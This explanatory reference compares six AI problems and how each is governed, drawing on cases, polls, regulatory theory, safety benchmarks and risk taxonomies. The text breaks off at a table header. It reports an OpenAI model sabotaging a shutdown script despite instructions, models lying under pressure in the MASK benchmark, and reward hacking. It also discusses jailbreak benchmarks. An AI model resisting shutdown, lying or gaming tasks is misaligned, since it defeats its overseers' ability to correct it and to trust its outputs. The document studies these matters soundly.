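# Six AI problems and how each is governed: hallucination, bias, copyright, job displacement, surveillance and existential risk

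## What are the six problems, and how did they come to be discussed as one?

The term artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions and, since the early 2020s, systems that write text and produce images on request. Public worry about AI centres on six problems. Language models state falsehoods as facts. Automated decisions treat some groups worse than others. Developers copy books, pictures and music to train their models. Employers use AI to do work that people were paid to do. Governments and companies use it to watch people. The sixth problem is that people might lose control of an AI system, with human extinction as the worst outcome.

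The six problems all involve AI but have little else in common. They differ in how the harm comes about and who bears it. Some arise when a system fails, and others when it does exactly what its owner wanted. Courts can remedy some of the damage with money, but some of it would be irreparable. Even so, politicians, journalists and pollsters often treat the six as a single subject.

### Six cases

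In March 2023 lawyers in New York who were suing the airline Avianca filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had made up. In June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The made-up decisions were an example of *hallucination*, in which a language model produces a plausible statement that is false or has no support in its sources.

In 2014, Amazon's engineers began building a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the tool marked down any résumé containing the word "women's". Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned the project. This fault is called *algorithmic bias*, which means systematically worse treatment, or worse accuracy, for some groups than for others.

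The copyright problem concerns what goes into a model as well as what comes out. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries and used some of them in training. The writers complained that it had taken their work without permission or payment, not that its models had malfunctioned.

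*Displacement* is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does tasks that people were paid to do. It can be hard to see, because jobs can disappear without anyone being dismissed. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office posts, such as those in human resources, and that AI and automation could replace about 7,800 of them within five years. Part of the cut would come from not replacing people who left. The person who loses out in such a case may be a graduate who never learns that the job existed.

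In April 2018, police arrested a wanted man in a crowd of about 60,000 at a pop concert in the Chinese city of Nanchang, after cameras at the entrance matched his face. *Surveillance* is a different sort of problem from a false citation because the system worked as the police intended. To find one man, the cameras had to check the faces of everyone else who walked past them.

The sixth problem, existential risk, has so far produced only an imagined case and some small precursors. The imagined case is an AI system that keeps acting against its operators' intentions after they have tried to correct it or switch it off, which is known as *loss of control*. One precursor came in May 2025, when the non-profit Palisade Research tested OpenAI's o3 model. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers could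 still end the experiment whenever they liked, and the worry is about a system that its operators could not stop.

### Basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, *harm* is the damage itself, and *risk* combines how likely the damage is with how bad it would be. In the Avianca case, the hazard was a chatbot that produces convincing citations whether or not the cited decisions exist. The harm was the time the court and the airline's lawyers spent looking for decisions that didn't exist. Stating the risk would require knowing how often lawyers file fake citations and how much harm each one does.

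In that case, OpenAI was the *developer*, the organisation that builds and trains a model. The law firm was the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. Amazon was both with its hiring tool.

The judge's fine was an *ex post* measure, meaning it applied after the harm had occurred, as lawsuits and compensation do. *Ex ante* measures, such as testing, licences and bans, apply beforehand. In May 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, adopted a small ex ante rule requiring lawyers in his court to certify that a person had checked anything an AI had drafted. Only ex ante measures are useful against human extinction, because no one would survive to sue or be compensated.

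A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most discussion of the worst outcomes concerns these models and their successors. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of very large harm from which humanity could recover. There is no agreed threshold for "very large". California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident, while a well-known 2023 forecasting study set it at the death of a tenth of humanity. *Existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow.

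### How the six became one subject

The six problems are discussed as one partly because the term "artificial intelligence" is so broad. US law defines it as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition covers Amazon's résumé scorer, the Nanchang cameras and ChatGPT, though they work very differently. A face matcher compares measurements of one image with measurements of others, while a language model generates text one fragment at a time, so evidence that one is dangerous may have no bearing on the other.

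The shared label "AI" makes it easy to list these problems together. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a web page called *Risks and Unknowns* that covers hallucination, intellectual property, job displacement, bias and privacy. It also covers AI that might seek power or pursue hidden goals, which it treats as a longer-term concern. The page's general advice is to combine technical solutions, policy frameworks and responsible practices. That is hard to dispute, but it is general enough to apply to almost any problem on the list.

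Two public appeals in 2023 did more to link these worries in people's minds. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In one paragraph the signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth and take over all the jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. They proposed the same remedy, a pause, for at least three separate problems.

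In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the second appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement itself covered only extinction, and the organisers acknowledged a broad range of other important and urgent risks separately, in a short preamble. But these company heads were now both warning of extinction and selling the chatbots that invented citations, and "AI risk" could mean either problem, depending on who was speaking.

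The vocabulary became looser still on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems and nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language, including a federal definition of the new term.

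The word "superintelligence" was already in use, usually for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. About two months after the order, Vermont senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Read literally under the federal usage, that ban would cover Amazon's résumé scorer. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep the term "AI", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "superintelligence" for models that meet or come close to the usual definition. Federal usage is also mixed. Giella found that half of the 12 science projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names.

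### What polls about "AI" measure

The same looseness affects opinion polls. Some pollsters ask how people feel about AI as a whole and others ask about a particular harm, and the two kinds of answer are easy to confuse.

For the general kind, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, all based on random samples. The share of positive answers depended heavily on the wording. The Pew Research Center offered a middle option, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% said more good. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In Pew's, the ratio was more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently.

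In each of two polls from September 2026, the same people answered both general and specific questions. Labow (2026) reports the first in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults for that poll, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The second is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

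| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 (in Roser) | AI in general: feelings about its growing use in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | AI in general: effect on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (in Labow) | AI in general: pace of development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
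| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Named aims: human control of AI; protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 call each an extremely or very important government priority |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Named harm: a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Choice between two harms | 52% more concerned about people using AI to do harm, 33% about autonomous AI agents |

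The survival figure has attracted the most attention. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because the question says "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair as long as "a risk" may be a very small one. The poll doesn't measure how probable people think it is. It also doesn't show that rogue AI is their main fear, because when the same respondents had to choose, most picked harm by human users.

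The AP-NORC priorities have a different weakness. Respondents could call every aim very important, so the near-tie between human control and workers' jobs does not show which they would give up first. The general question about pace hides even more. For the Associated Press's story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He and a neighbour who fears extinction might want entirely different remedies, but a question about pace would count them together.

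Political divisions can also change when a question names a harm. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, yet similar shares of both parties wanted human control and protection for workers. Extinction has become more divisive. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely moved among conservatives (45%, then 44%). YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, a method that Roser excluded as prone to bias, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact levels.

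*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two sides. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist formerly at Google, and others who study the social effects of AI stress bias, surveillance and the taking of data and labour. Gebru and three colleagues answered the March 2023 letter by pointing to harms already under way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Bengio stress loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns about both catastrophe and the loss of entry-level jobs, so he is hard to place in either group. Trade unions concentrate on displacement, authors and publishers on copyright, and civil-liberties groups on surveillance. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, sees heavy regulation itself as a danger. Some commentators, such as Albergotti (2026) in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argue that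 talk of extinction obscures economic and social risks, a claim that researchers had already tested in experiments. Hardly any group makes hallucination its main concern, and dealing with it has mostly fallen to judges, professional bodies and the people about whom a chatbot has said something false.

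## What goes wrong when they are treated as one problem?

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes an imaginary world in which people have only one word, "vehicle", for cars, bikes, buses and spacecraft. They argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When engineers build a faster rocket, customers call their car dealers to ask about the new models. Fraudsters do well because buyers can't tell which claims to believe.

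They complain mainly about two kinds of software sharing the name "AI". Chatbots and image generators have improved quickly. They argue that programs that predict what will happen to a particular person often do not work at all, yet benefit from the same excitement. They describe an 85-year-old American whose insurer relied on a program's estimate that she would be ready to leave care after 17 days. After 17 days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but the insurer stopped paying anyway.

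The comparison is limited because trucks and bikes are different machines, whereas a single chatbot can invent a citation, favour one group of job applicants and reproduce a page of someone's novel. Sorting AI by technology would therefore resolve only part of the confusion. Lawmakers also need to distinguish the harms, because a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Rules that miss their target

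*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), written by lawyers and computer scientists mostly at Stanford, describes two ways a regulatory proposal can go wrong. A *regulatory mismatch* is a rule that does not reduce the harm lawmakers meant it to reduce. A *value conflict* is a rule that serves one aim but undermines another that society also holds.

A rule's wording may not match its aim, or what companies do to comply with it. Suppose a law required companies to use differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data so that nobody can pick out an individual. The protection depends on a few numerical settings. If the law let companies choose those settings, a company could comply while adding too little noise to protect anyone.

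Values can conflict even when a rule works. To check whether a program treats racial groups differently, officials need data on race, which privacy law discourages them from collecting. Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 US federal agencies cited data problems as an obstacle to such checks. A promise to make AI private, fair, transparent and accurate all at once hides these trade-offs. A promise to tackle "AI risk" also makes mismatches hard to spot, because it doesn't specify which harm should be reduced.

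Lawmakers often propose four tools for governing AI. *Disclosure* requires developers or deployers to publish information about a system, while *registration* requires them to give it to the government. *Licensing* forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until the government approves it. *Auditing* brings in someone to check that a system meets a rule or standard, as New York City requires for some hiring software.

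Suppose that a developer needed a licence to release any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Suppose also that a separate disclosure rule covered training data, test results and the places where a system is in use. Guha and colleagues do not take the six problems one by one, but their way of testing a proposal gives roughly these results:

| Problem | Licence for large models | Public disclosure |
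|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Could require a minimum level of accuracy, but would not make a lawyer check a citation | Would show how often a model errs, but users would have to act on the warning |
| Bias | Would miss small systems such as Amazon's résumé scorer | Would tell applicants that software had scored them and could expose unequal results, but would not correct the scores |
| Copyright | Would change nothing unless approval depended on where the training data came from | Would tell writers whether a developer had used their books, but not whether it owed them money |
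| Displacement | Would do little, since an approved model can replace a clerk as well as an unapproved one | Would show where employers use AI, but would not save a job |
| Surveillance | Would miss face-matching systems that are too small to need a licence | Would tell people where the cameras are, but they might have no way to refuse |
| Existential risk | Could stop a dangerous release, but not an accident during training or inside the company | Would let outsiders see test results, but would not stop anything |

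The licence comes closest to fitting existential risk, and some proposals try to close the remaining gap by licensing development as well as release. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. A 2023 bill from the US senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham used sales and monthly users instead. OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a test based on users could have missed the company that set off the debate.

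Regulators would also need something to test. A general-purpose model has no single use that a test could imitate, the way a crash test imitates a real accident, and its developer may alter it after approval. Licensing is much further along where the use is narrow. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, each with a stated purpose that officials could judge it against. For general models, Guha and colleagues also expect a value conflict, because large companies can afford a long approval process more easily than smaller rivals.

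A disclosure rule addresses more of the six problems, but mostly by giving information to people who then need some other power to act on it. Copyright owners gain the most because they already have a right to sue and may lack only the evidence. The rule is also hard to carry out, because some of the information may be impossible to collect and an agency needs technical staff to verify the rest.

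The article's most striking example concerns biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them. The result helped prompt calls for restrictions on large models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and argued that tighter control of laboratories and materials might do more good. The example is dated, because far stronger models have appeared since 2023, but the question of how much a model adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere is still relevant.

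### One score for "safety"

Measuring safety raises a similar problem. Researchers use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and a developer can cite a good result as evidence that its model is safe. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far such results reflect a model's general capability rather than its safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

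They first built a measure of general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's "capabilities score".

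They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

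| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding social bias | BBQ (ambiguous questions), CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | −37.3%, 28.5%, 33.2% |
| Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | Three sets of "jailbreaks" | −28.4% to −42.8% |
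| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability, so a developer can raise its "safety" score on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such a gain as progress on safety. They criticise Google DeepMind, for example, for citing a part of the BBQ bias test that mostly measures question-answering ability and was included only as a point of comparison.

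The pattern also differs by problem. More capable models repeated fewer misconceptions, differed little on bias, and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Averaging the three results would hide these differences. No benchmark in the study measured copying, lost jobs or surveillance, so even a perfect average would provide no evidence about those three problems.

Sometimes the choice of formula alone changes the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for instance if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, this score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration error separately, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

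A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If better models make fewer false statements, their users are better off, and the researchers accept that some problems may shrink without special effort. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The models were from 2024 and earlier, so the exact figures may not hold today.

A single score can also combine honesty with accuracy, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures separately. The researchers gave each model a task with a reason to state something false, such as writing publicity for a company, and then asked it neutral questions about the same fact to establish what it "believed". If its statement in the task contradicted that belief, they counted a lie, whether or not the belief was correct. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation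 of 87.3%), while honesty fell (−59.9%). Hallucination and lying can produce the same false sentence, but more knowledge would help only with hallucination.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Three safety tests ranked the same 18 models in three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came top on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but bottom at recognising harmless behaviour on another test, R-Judge. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe, which raises a weak model's score. R-Judge has a different flaw. A program that labelled every case "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models.

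Their results also show the risk of relying too heavily on any one correlation. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). With 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The finding that tests disagree looks more robust. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found little agreement among four agent tests on 12 models, and none of the 14 models compared in *DeepSight* (2026) led on every measure.

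*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. If a test covered several problems and was scored by pass rate alone, an invented citation and a usable recipe for nerve gas would each count as one failure. The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. This is a particular weakness in testing for loss of control, because nobody has yet seen it happen.

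### Matching the tool to the harm

Older research on accidents and pollution can help somewhat in choosing policy tools. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out four conditions for deciding between lawsuits after harm occurs and rules beforehand.

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands the risk better than officials do, the threat of a lawsuit lets it choose its own precautions. If officials know more, they should set the rule.
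- **Ability to pay.** A company that could never pay for all the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. In a later survey, Shavell discusses this as the "judgment-proof problem".
- **The chance of a lawsuit.** The threat is weak if victims do not know who harmed them, or if each loses too little to bother suing.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money mainly when harm has occurred, whereas officials have to enforce a rule on careful and careless companies alike.

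In the Avianca case, all four factors favoured a penalty after the fact. The lawyers could easily have checked the citations, they could pay a $5,000 fine, the other side was almost certain to look the cases up, and the judge could act without a new agency. By contrast, a woman whose application was marked down by Amazon's résumé scorer would have had no way of knowing, so testing the scorer before use would have protected her better than a right to sue.

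The conditions can also conflict. The developer of a frontier model usually knows more about it than any official, which favours lawsuits, but may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which favours rules set in advance. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) analyses this kind of situation. In its model, regulation falls short because officials know too little, and liability falls short because some injurers escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full. It finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

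Shavell was writing about accidents, however, and two of the six problems, job displacement and surveillance, are not accidents. An employer that replaces clerks with software has usually broken no law, and the police in Nanchang scanned the crowd deliberately. A legislature has to decide whether it wants to prevent such actions before it can usefully ask whether lawsuits or regulation would prevent them better.

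Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn's *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002) sorts hazards by likelihood and severity, by how sure experts are of both, and by features such as how long the damage takes to appear and whether it can be undone. It groups them into six classes, named after figures in Greek myth, and sets out three strategies for dealing with them.

For two of the classes, they recommended *risk-based* management, which means reducing the possible damage and preparing for emergencies. The Sword of Damocles is a very unlikely disaster, such as the failure of a large dam. Cyclops is a disaster whose probability is poorly known, such as an earthquake. They recommended *precaution*, which means containing a hazard while learning more about it, for Pythia, where both the likelihood and the damage are uncertain, and for Pandora's box, where the damage could also be widespread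 and irreversible. For the remaining classes they proposed *discourse*, meaning public debate and efforts to build trust. Cassandra is a serious and likely harm that people neglect because it arrives late, and Medusa is a risk that frightens the public much more than it worries experts.

Loss of control looks like a Pandora's box risk, which would justify precaution. Job displacement could be a Cassandra risk if the losses build up slowly. The scheme is less useful for copyright, where the dispute is about ownership, and for surveillance that works as its owners intend. It leaves small, familiar risks to routine regulation, and most invented citations probably belong in that group.

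A bigger difficulty is that people have to agree on the facts before they can agree on a risk's class. Someone who thinks fears of extinction are overblown would put the risk in the Medusa class and want to reassure the public instead of restricting developers. Klinke and Renn's classes make that disagreement easier to see, but they cannot settle it.

### The case for keeping them together

A broad category can still be useful in politics. Novelists, lorry drivers and people who fear extinction may each be too few to persuade a legislature to act, but they can all support a demand to regulate AI. The US Senate proposals of 2023 drew support from both parties. Warren, a Democrat, worked with Graham, a Republican, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, drew up a framework that combined licensing, registration, audits and disclosure. The Warren–Graham bill still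 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Those who defend treating the six problems as one can also point to tools that help with several of them. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on work by Guha and colleagues, favours two. One is adverse event reporting, in which people tell the government about harm from AI much as doctors report the side effects of drugs. The other is outside auditing overseen by the government. Both would help officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff, which matters because fewer than 1% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2022 went into public service. A shared register would also help by showing whether two reports concern the same model.

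This is a good answer as far as gathering information goes. One reporting system could take in invented citations, biased rejections and cases of a model resisting shutdown. It would work less well for jobs that employers never advertised, or for surveillance that its targets don't know about. Writers in copyright disputes already have a reason to collect their own evidence and take it to court.

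It is a weaker answer on remedies, because officials who received those reports would still need to fine a lawyer in one case, order changes to a hiring tool in another and perhaps halt a model's release in a third. The political coalition faces the same difficulty when its members draft a law. A licence for large models might satisfy those who fear extinction, but it would do almost nothing for a lorry driver whose employer is buying self-driving lorries.

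## How do risk taxonomies tell AI problems apart?

Klinke and Renn designed their classes for all kinds of hazards, from dams to earthquakes. Researchers, companies and governments have also drawn up *risk taxonomies* specifically for AI, schemes that sort possible harms into named categories by cause, effect or severity. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that there are dozens of others. Their terms often conflict. Two taxonomies may define "privacy" differently or give the same problem different names.

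### How MIT built its repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions have tried to combine these schemes in the AI Risk Repository, a free online database. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks.

The team searched academic databases for documents, using inclusion rules set in advance. They then asked the people who wrote them to suggest others, and checked the works these documents cited and the works that cited them. From each document they copied out every risk, with a quotation and a page number. The first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. Three updates had added the other 31 frameworks by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

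The team then sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts from an existing scheme. Coders put each risk into that scheme, changed the categories when something did not fit, and repeated the process until they could place everything. They ended up with two schemes because the documents mixed two kinds of category. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" describes how harm comes about, while "noisy training data" describes a particular hazard, and neither fits inside the other.

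The first scheme, the *causal taxonomy*, asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity.** Does the risk come from a decision or action by people, or by an AI system?
- **Intent.** Is the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing some goal?
- **Timing.** Does the risk arise before or after the system is in use?

An earlier edition of the paper, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), gives the shares as of 2025, when the database held 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. The source documents attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to people. They described 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The remaining risks in each case were ambiguous or fit neither category.

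These figures count what people have written about, so they don't measure how likely any risk is. A document that divides bias into ten types adds ten times as many entries as one that treats it as a single problem. The coders also recorded each risk as its source presented it. If one paper attributes a hiring program's rejection of women to the program and another attributes it to the engineers who chose the training data, the same rejection can appear once under "AI" and once under "human".

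"Timing" refers to a stage in a system's life, not to the near or distant future. A false citation from last week and an imagined takeover by a widely used system in 2050 would both count as post-deployment. The causal scheme comes from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who left "deployment" undefined. The MIT team took it to mean use by end users and not just by developers, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. On that reading, an accident during a company's internal test is a pre-deployment risk, even if it damages someone else's computers.

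The second scheme, the *domain taxonomy*, sorts risks by type of harm or hazard into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT adapted it from a scheme for language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) note in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that the main change was the addition of a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers both unreliable systems and systems that pursue goals of their own. In 2025 this domain held 26% of all entries, more than any of the original six.

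On average, documents in the database covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covered 19. Two experts who have each read a report on "AI risk" may therefore have read about different risks. The taxonomy gives them a common list, which is why *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used its subdomains rather than the US government's categories or the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act.

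The domains still overlap. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's risks into the seven domains again, and it matched the human coders 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches weren't clear errors. One entry covered the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information, discrimination and leaks of private data. The human coders had filed it under discrimination and toxicity, while the model put it under misinformation.

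### Where the six problems land

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines every category in both schemes. The six cases at the start of this reference fit those definitions roughly as follows.

| Problem and case | Entity, intent, timing | Closest subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: the Avianca brief | AI, unintentional, after deployment | False or misleading information |
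| Bias: Amazon's résumé scorer | Human or AI, unintentional, before deployment (the data) or after (the scores) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; unequal performance across groups |
| Copyright: the suit against Anthropic | Human, intentional, before deployment | None of its own |
| Displacement: IBM's back-office posts | Human, intentional, after deployment | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
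| Surveillance: the Nanchang concert | Human, intentional, after deployment | Compromise of privacy; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Existential risk: loss of control | AI, intent unclear, before or after deployment | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; loss of human agency; weapons and mass harm; competitive dynamics; multi-agent risks |

Hallucination is the easiest of the six problems to classify. MIT's taxonomy puts it under false or misleading information, and so does *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which built its own categories from Reddit comments and compared them with MIT's. The Avianca case also falls under a second MIT domain, which has a subdomain for people trusting AI too much.

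Bias falls under two categories, one for worse treatment of some groups and one for worse accuracy for some groups. Job displacement is also easy to find, although it shares a subdomain with inequality and bad working conditions. Job losses in art, music or writing might instead go under "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort".

Surveillance is harder to place because two subdomains each cover part of it. One deals with systems that leak or infer private information without consent. The other, in the domain for malicious actors, covers "malicious surveillance" meant to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour. The police in Nanchang were looking for a wanted man and probably wouldn't describe themselves as malicious actors. The privacy category fits the other 60,000 people in the crowd better, but it was written with leaks and inferences in mind and barely covers whether a government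 should be allowed to scan a crowd at all.

Three subdomains mention issues related to copyright, but none covers Andrea Bartz's complaint that a company copied her books without permission. The privacy subdomain mentions the loss of "confidential intellectual property", which describes a trade secret better than a published novel. The fraud subdomain mentions plagiarism, and the one on devaluation mentions the reproduction of human creativity. A researcher could search the database for the word "copyright", but could not use its 24 subdomains to count how often the problem comes up.

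Existential risk has the opposite difficulty because it falls under several subdomains. An engineered pandemic belongs under weapons, an AI system that resists its operators under "AI pursuing its own goals", and a permanent dictatorship probably under the centralisation of power. These subdomains also contain much smaller harms. "AI pursuing its own goals" covers both a system that ends human civilisation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task, such as a coding test, without doing what its designers wanted.

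The everyday names fit risk taxonomies unevenly because they describe different sorts of thing. Hallucination is a kind of output, and bias is a pattern across many outputs. Copyright is a branch of law, job displacement is an effect on workers, surveillance is an activity, and existential risk is defined by the size of the loss. One system could involve all six, so adding up the counts for each problem would not reliably give a total for "AI harm".

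Each scheme also misses distinctions that the other makes. Job displacement and surveillance have the same causal codes, since both come from the deliberate use of a finished system, and only the domain scheme separates them. The causal scheme is unclear about loss of control, because it defines an intentional harm as the expected outcome of pursuing a goal but does not specify whether the goal is the machine's or its designers'.

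### Schemes that divide AI risk differently

Four other well-known schemes show how far the result depends on what the scheme is for.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts to inform governments, divides risks mainly by source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories give a government a starting point for choosing a response. It might deny a criminal access to a model, require a developer to repair a faulty one, and use tax or employment policy to address harm that arises from millions of people using AI as intended. But the scheme doesn't separate risks by severity, so an invented court decision and an AI system that nobody can stop both count as malfunctions.

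Weidinger and colleagues sort risks by their effects. Their scheme has six groups and 21 subcategories, and the groups include misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. It suits researchers who want to know who might be hurt, and how, before they release a language model. In later work they added three layers at which harm can originate: what the system can do, how people use it, and its effect on society. MIT's extra domain suggests that a system that acts against its operators fit poorly into the original groups.

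Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety start from catastrophic outcomes and work backwards to four possible causes: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They include races between companies and careless safety habits in laboratories, which are not harms in themselves, because someone could intervene there before a catastrophe happened. The scheme leaves out harms that stay small, however often they occur.

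In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a generative AI profile for organisations that build or use such systems. It lists 12 risks and suggests actions for each, under the four headings of NIST's general framework (govern, map, measure and manage). Hallucination, which NIST calls "confabulation", and intellectual property each have an entry. The profile leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It also doesn't list job displacement, perhaps because one organisation can do little about the labour market by managing its own software.

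| Problem | International AI Safety Report | Weidinger and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
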